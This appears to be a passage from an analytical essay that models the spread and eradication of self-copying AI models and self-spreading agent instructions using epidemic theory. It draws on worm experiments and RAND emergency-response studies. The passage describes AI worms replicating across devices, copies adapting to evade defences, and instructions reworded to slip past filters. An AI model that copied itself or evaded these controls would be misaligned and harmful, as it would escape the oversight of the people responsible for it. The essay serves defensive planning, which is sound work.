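Extra links help an infection spread when the rate per link is fixed, but they can make a convention harder to overturn. When committed agents, which always use the new word, were placed at random, conventions among GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents were hardest to overturn in the fully connected population. For Phi-4, a median of 29 per cent of agents had to be committed to overturn the more popular word in that population, compared with 13 per cent when each agent had four links. On a sparse network, some agents probably have several committed neighbours by chance, and the new word can take hold around them first.

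Results varied widely around the medians, depending on the model and the words. In six of nine word pairs, 32 or fewer committed Llama agents out of 10,000 could overturn the less popular word. In 27 cases across the study, at least 95 per cent of agents had to be committed. The average critical share for hubs on the most uneven network was 9 per cent, more than three times the median. However, in every case, placing committed agents at hubs took no more of them than placing them at random, and random placement took no more than using the least connected positions. Anyone with the map needed to immunise hubs could also use it to decide where to place committed agents.

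### Why there is no measured threshold

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closest to estimating a threshold in *From Spark to Fire*, where they fitted a spreading model to factual errors passing through small teams of agents. In their model, the errors spread under the same eigenvalue condition as an ordinary infection. But the fitted recovery rates were between zero and 2.5 per cent per round, so close to zero that small measurement errors can change the ratio of spread to recovery enormously. Xie and colleagues therefore advise against relying on that ratio.

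More links raise R only if they increase the total amount an agent communicates. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) prove this for a simple model in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. R grows with the number of links if each link carries a fixed amount of exposure. But if each agent divides a fixed amount among its contacts, R is the same on every network, because a hub sends no more in total than any other agent.

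Niu and colleagues also gave one of six agents a false claim and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it. The average was 0.67 with two links per agent, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five, so a third of the exposed neighbours accepted the claim each time. The design fixed this fraction, because agents saw a reliability score for each source and always trusted the higher one, and the false claim outscored the private information of two agents in six. The experiment confirms that acceptances rise in proportion to links when exposure per link is fixed, but it doesn't show how real agents divide their communication.

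Calculating a threshold for a real agent network would require measuring, on that network, who reads whose text, how often a reader adopts an instruction and passes it on, and how long it keeps doing so. The Moltbook studies cover part of who reads whose text, while AgentWorm and *Share-Borne AI Virus* measure how often instructions are adopted and passed on, but in artificial settings. The recovery rates, which determine how long an agent keeps passing an instruction on, are either assumed or fitted at values close to zero. No one has yet varied how easily an instruction spreads on a real agent network to find the point at which it stops persisting.

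## Could a replicating AI be driven extinct?

A self-copying model or a self-spreading instruction could be extinct in the weaker sense that no copy is running anywhere, or in the stronger sense that no copy exists that anyone could restart. Nobody has caught smallpox in the wild since 1977, but it is extinct only in the weaker sense because laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold samples of the virus.

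For a worm built on an open-weight model, the stronger kind of extinction is practically impossible. The weights are on public websites and on the drives of everyone who has downloaded them. The software and instructions that turn the model into a worm are small enough to survive in a backup or a security researcher's archive. A self-spreading instruction can survive as text in a file that an agent may one day open. Extinction is more feasible for a model whose weights have never been public. *Personality self-replicators* notes that some companies have begun to guard against the theft of weights, and if only a few stolen copies existed, someone might be able to destroy them all.

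Stored copies can restart an infection after the last running copy has stopped. If 1,000 stored copies remain and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of starting up again, there will be about ten restarts a year. If the reproduction number R is 0.5, each restart leads to about two copies in total before it dies out. If R is 7, about six restarts in seven lead to a lasting outbreak. Destroying 99 per cent of the stored copies would cut the restarts to one every ten years, delaying the next outbreak but not ruling it out. To make the weaker kind of extinction last, defenders would have to keep R below 1 long after the threat seemed to be over.

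After an extinction, some people would deliberately start new outbreaks. In a report for GovAI, Halstead and Righetti note that from 1998 to 2005 individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. Halstead and Righetti expect many people to launch worms again if AI lowers the skill required.

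### The argument from the 2001 result

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's result suggests a pessimistic argument about even the weaker kind of extinction. It rests on these premises:

- A machine or agent that loses the infection can catch it again.
- The contact network is scale-free, with a degree exponent γ no higher than 3.
- Hubs pass the infection on in proportion to their number of links.
- Removal is equally likely everywhere, because nobody coordinates it.
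- The network is very large.

If all of these hold, the epidemic threshold is close to zero. Halving the spreading rate, or cutting it to a tenth, makes the infection rarer but doesn't end it. Defenders would have to stop the spread almost completely.

This argument relies on an analogy, because its premises come from a model of computer viruses. The philosopher of science John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), holds that an analogy supports a conclusion only through facts that both cases share. Computer viruses and self-copying models both need an existing copy to make a new one, and people can remove copies of either. These facts support the conclusion that the number of copies shrinks when R is below 1. They don't support a vanishing threshold, which depends on how hubs catch and transmit the infection. Calling an AI system a virus therefore doesn't establish anything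 about hubs, and each premise needs its own evidence.

### Catching the infection again

It is reasonable to assume that a self-copying model that can find its own way into machines could reinfect them, because patching one flaw leaves others for it to try.

A simple device, however, may have few other ways in. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) reports that the way in during Anthropic's experiments was an unprotected Android Debug Bridge, a tool for controlling a device from another computer. A software update that required a login would close this route on every device that installed it.

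Owners of cheap devices may never install an update that fixes the flaw, and when they replace those devices, the new ones may have the same flaw. Even with lasting immunity, a first outbreak could still occur on a large scale-free network, though the claim that the infection persists afterwards would be undermined.

AI agents can catch a self-spreading instruction again from infected files. But thousands of agents may run on the same model, so if its developer trains the model to ignore the instruction, they all become resistant at once, which rarely happens with separately owned machines. The protection lasts until someone finds a new wording that works.

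### Hubs among machines

A model that scans for vulnerable machines can try any address on the internet, as Slammer did, so infected machines all have about the same number of links. Other methods could create hubs. For example, a model that used stolen passwords could reach more machines from an administrator's computer than from a TV box.

An AI on a hub can infect other machines only as fast as it can copy itself. The slow models that Zhou and Freeman describe would need hours or days of computing to take over each new device, so a machine that could reach 10,000 others would infect them no faster than one that could reach 100. Bartha and colleagues' theorem for capped hubs therefore applies, and if a copy makes fewer than one new copy on average before someone removes it, the infection dies out whatever the network looks like.

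This objection defeats the argument from the 2001 result for self-copying models, even if the network is scale-free and cleaned machines are easy to reinfect. Slowing each copy down can end the infection, even if no copy is stopped completely.

Fast machines could still act as hubs. Suppose 1 per cent of vulnerable machines have powerful processors and make new copies 100 times as fast as the rest. If copies pick their targets at random, these machines double the average R. If copies instead target machines in proportion to their speed, the fast machines raise R about 51-fold, because the machines that infect the most others are also the most likely to be infected. ⟨k²⟩ matters in a network with hubs for the same reason. The effect fades once most of the fast machines are infected. The fast machines are also an obvious place for defenders to start, because owners usually know if they have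 a powerful GPU, while the hubs in a contact network may be unknown to anyone.

### Hubs among agents

Hubs are more plausible for self-spreading instructions, because writing a post takes the same amount of computing whether ten agents read it or 10,000 do. An agent can therefore transmit an instruction in proportion to its number of readers, unless it has to write to each of them separately.

To matter for the threshold, though, such an agent must also be unusually likely to catch the instruction. Let k_in be the number of agents whose text a given agent reads, and k_out the number that read its text. In mean-field theory, with each link transmitting at the same rate,

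R = λ⟨k_in k_out⟩/⟨k⟩,

where ⟨k⟩ is the average of either number. If k_in and k_out are unrelated, ⟨k_in k_out⟩ equals ⟨k⟩², so R is λ⟨k⟩ and the threshold is 1/⟨k⟩, as it is in a network without hubs. This agrees with Müller and Metz's result for one-way links.

An agent that reads a whole forum and sends a summary to thousands of subscribers would have many incoming and outgoing links. A popular agent that reads very little would have few incoming links. The Moltbook studies counted comments, so they can't show how common either kind of agent is. The epidemic threshold could vanish even without a power-law distribution of links, but Bhamidi and colleagues' theorem assumes two-way links that stay in place, and many Moltbook accounts were short-lived.

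### Who removes the copies, and from how many hosts

Owners of household devices remove infections independently, if at all. National programmes against Conficker made no visible difference to its decline. Governments would probably work together more closely against an AI that was attacking them, but they might start late. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior advisers to the US president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was responsible proved key to shaping the international response. If copies doubled every three days, their number would grow about a thousandfold during a month spent on this.

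The company that runs an agent forum is better placed, because it can search every post and delete the infected ones. It would probably check the most widely read accounts first, and in Dezső and Barabási's equations any bias towards curing hubs restores an epidemic threshold. The company can't clean files that agents keep on their owners' computers, so removal there would be much closer to the uncoordinated removal that the argument assumes.

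Current populations are also small by the theory's standards. Zhang and colleagues counted about 40,000 OpenClaw agents, and the two million devices in the Kimwolf network could hold about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model that Anthropic tested. With preferential attachment and an average of six links per node, the mean-field formula gives a threshold of 0.063 for 40,000 nodes and 0.057 for 133,000. Both are just over a third of the 0.167 threshold for a network where every node has six links. A smaller γ would lower them further, but the threshold in a population of this size could still be well above zero.

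### When the shape of the network matters

If an infection spreads easily, it persists with or without hubs. The table uses the mean-field equations to compare two networks with an average of six links per node. In one, every node has six links, and the other is a preferential-attachment network of a million nodes. The percentages are the share of nodes infected in the steady state.

| R if every node has six links | λ | Six links per node | Preferential attachment |
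|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.033 | dies out | dies out |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | dies out | 3% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 33% | 37% |
| 7 | 1.17 | 86% | 82% |

The infection's survival depends on hubs only when the R in the first column is between about 0.3 and 1. If an AI model's copies doubled in number every three days and each lasted a month, its R would be about 7, so its survival would depend little on whether its contact network was scale-free.

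The 2001 result could matter even for a strong infection if defenders weaken it. To end the infection in the last row by slowing its spread, they would have to cut λ by a factor of 7 if every node had six links, but by a factor of 24 on the preferential-attachment network. A tenfold cut would end the infection on the first network but leave about 10 per cent of nodes infected on the second. This difference matters mainly for instructions that agents broadcast, since a self-copying model can't use all of a hub's links at the full rate.

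### Removing copies faster than they appear

Defenders don't need a map of the network to estimate how much they must do, because they can measure how fast the number of copies is growing. If it doubles every three days, as in the earlier example, the growth rate is

ln 2/3 ≈ 0.23 per day.

Extinction therefore requires removing running copies at a continuous rate of more than 23 per cent per day, in addition to any removal already taking place. A single sweep each day would have to remove about 21 per cent.

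In mean-field theory, this rule works with or without hubs, because hubs increase the early growth rate by as much as they increase the removal required. The rule is less exact if each machine has fixed contacts, since a cleaned machine can be reinfected by a machine it infected. In a network where every machine has six links, each newly infected machine adds five onward links and uses up one, so without removal the infection initially grows at 4ν, where ν is the infection rate per link. The simulated threshold is 0.2026, so removal has to reach 4.9ν. For a doubling time of three days, this raises the required removal from 23 to about 29 per cent a day.

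Owners removed Conficker far more slowly. The number of infected machines fell by 0.9 per cent a week, or 0.13 per cent a day. If new infections offset half of the removals, owners were cleaning or replacing about 0.26 per cent of infected machines a day. Stopping a population that doubles every three days would require a removal rate about 90 times as high.

Automatic measures can work much faster than owners acting one by one. An update that removed the infection from 90 per cent of devices within ten days, at a steady rate, would remove 23 per cent of the remaining copies a day. This would only just halt the growth if the cleaned devices could be infected again, but it would do much better if the update also prevented reinfection.

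Driving the AI extinct takes a lot of work if defenders remove copies only slightly faster than it makes new ones. The next table starts from two million copies and assumes that vulnerable machines remain plentiful.

| Added removal per day | What happens | Time to fall to one copy | Copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | keeps growing | never | no limit |
| 25% | falls by 1.9% a day | 2.1 years | 26 million |
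| 30% | falls by 7% a day | 7 months | 9 million |
| 46% | falls by 23% a day | 9 weeks | 4 million |

If defenders removed 25 per cent of the copies each day, they would have to remove 13 times as many copies in total as there were at the start, because the remaining copies keep making new ones.

If defenders can slow the spread, they don't need to remove copies as quickly. If they could block half of all new infections, the growth rate before removal would fall from 23 to 12 per cent a day, and removing slightly more than 12 per cent of copies a day would end the infection. This kind of partial success should be possible whenever each copy's total output is limited, although the pessimistic argument rules it out.

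The required removal rate is very sensitive to how quickly a copy can set up the next one. Red Code reports Anthropic's estimates that preparing devices to run a model takes 28 to 51 hours with a Qwen model of 9 billion parameters and 71 to 150 hours with the larger Gemma model. These are not doubling times, because searching for vulnerable devices and recovering from failed attempts would also slow the spread. If each copy produced one new copy in that time with no other delays, the required removal rate would range from 59 per cent a day at 28 hours to 11 per cent a day at 150 hours.

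### Copies that adapt

In the SIS model, λ stays constant throughout an outbreak. But a self-copying AI model might find a way round the defences, and a person or an agent might reword an instruction so that a filter no longer catches it.

This makes it risky to push R only slightly below 1. Suppose there are 100,000 copies and, for illustration, one new copy in 1,000 can evade the defence. If R is 0.9, the infection produces another 900,000 copies before it dies out, and about 900 of them can evade the defence. If R is 0.5, it produces another 100,000, of which about 100 can. Any copy that evades the defence could start a new outbreak with a higher R.

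Using several defences that fail for different reasons would help. If a copy had to evade two independent defences, with a one in 1,000 chance of evading each, only about one copy in a million would succeed. Even at an R of 0.9, the outbreak would then produce about one such copy on average. The benefit would be smaller if copies could overcome one defence, spread more easily as a result, and overcome the other later.

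Adaptation can also weaken an infection. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, chains of infection were shorter when each agent had to rewrite the instruction. A model could likewise save mistaken notes for its later copies. No experiment has measured how often AI worms adapt successfully when defenders also change their methods.

### Model providers, download sites and hardware

Many agents run on models from a few companies. Nolan notes that the largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down. These companies could therefore block an instruction that spreads among agents using their models.

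One company acting alone may not be able to drive a replicating AI extinct. Blocking an instruction on one company's models is like immunising the agents that use them. In Zhang and colleagues' model, 5 per cent of infected agents recover in each cycle, so the infection dies out only if each infected agent infects fewer than about 0.05 others per cycle. Without a block, each infects between 2.0 and 4.2 others, so the block would have to cover 97 to 99 per cent of agents. If agents had one contact per cycle instead of five, and infection succeeded at the average rate, the block would have to cover about 92 per cent. All the large providers would have to take part, and agents that could switch to a model on their owners' computers might still escape the block.

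Companies could lower the required coverage by clearing the instruction from agents' memories as well as blocking it. But the text would remain in files elsewhere and could start spreading again if someone opened them with an unprotected agent.

Blocking a website that hosts weights does less to stop self-copying models, because an infected machine can also send the weights itself. Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off.

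Cutting off access to more capable models might not slow it much either. According to Red Code, Anthropic gave the small Qwen model advice from its much stronger Opus 4.8 on one setup task and found no measurable improvement. Advice could still help with harder steps, such as breaking into a well-protected machine.

Hardware constrains very large models more, because they could run only in data centres with enough suitable chips, where operators could inspect or disconnect the machines. A small model could run on many more machines, whose owners rarely check them. The most capable models are therefore the easiest to eradicate, but this would change if small models could do the same things.

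### Options for a worldwide emergency

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, examines measures with global reach that the US government might be able to take alone and at short notice if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. In one scenario, an AI uses the internet to copy itself across the world's computers and coordinate the copies. Vermeer cites *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of the AI evaluation group METR, for this scenario.

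The most destructive measure would be to detonate nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer estimates that one detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Buildings would shield many machines, other countries might retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the AI might be able to restore itself from backups. The damage to power and communications could also hinder people fighting the AI more than it hindered the AI.

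Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but hard to do completely. The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine of the 12 organisations that operate its root servers have their headquarters in the United States. Turning off all the root servers would make most name lookups fail after about a day, but an AI could use numerical addresses instead. Vermeer also considers disconnecting exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest, along with important groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic.

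These exchange points are hubs of the physical internet but may not be hubs for the infection. After a shutdown, traffic could still take slower routes, and copies could reach vulnerable machines on the same local network. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown could contain an AI but not eradicate it, and that people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

Containment alone would take a long time to eliminate a replicating AI. Suppose a shutdown stops all copying and copies last a month on average. After a week, their number would have fallen by 21 per cent. If copying then resumed with a three-day doubling time, the number would recover in about a day. Reducing two million copies to one would require a shutdown of about 14 months, or more than 14 years if copies lasted a year on average.

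Vermeer finds AI tools more promising, though still highly speculative. One would multiply on infected networks and use up the computing power that the hostile AI needs. If it took over vulnerable machines at random, it would have to occupy about 86 per cent of them to bring an R of 7 down to 1. Another tool, which Vermeer calls a hunter/killer AI, would search for copies of the hostile AI and delete them. It could use whole data centres, whereas the hostile AI might have only the machines it could break into. But a tool capable of defeating the hostile AI might itself be hard to control, and restricting it might make it too weak.

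Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, suggested that people may need to release AI agents that act like white blood cells against hostile ones. The worm Welchia did something similar in 2003 when it deleted the Blaster worm, but its scanning overloaded many networks. A tool that spread only by following infected machines would have trouble finding the last few copies because it would have fewer leads. Checking every machine would avoid this problem but would require access to far more computers than the FBI's warrants covered in its operation against PlugX.

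Vermeer judges that none of these measures is likely to be reliable and recommends preventing such an emergency. If governments planned together beforehand, they could also respond quickly at the local and national level. Vermeer does not assess local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, but says they would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse where defenders can identify specific targets.
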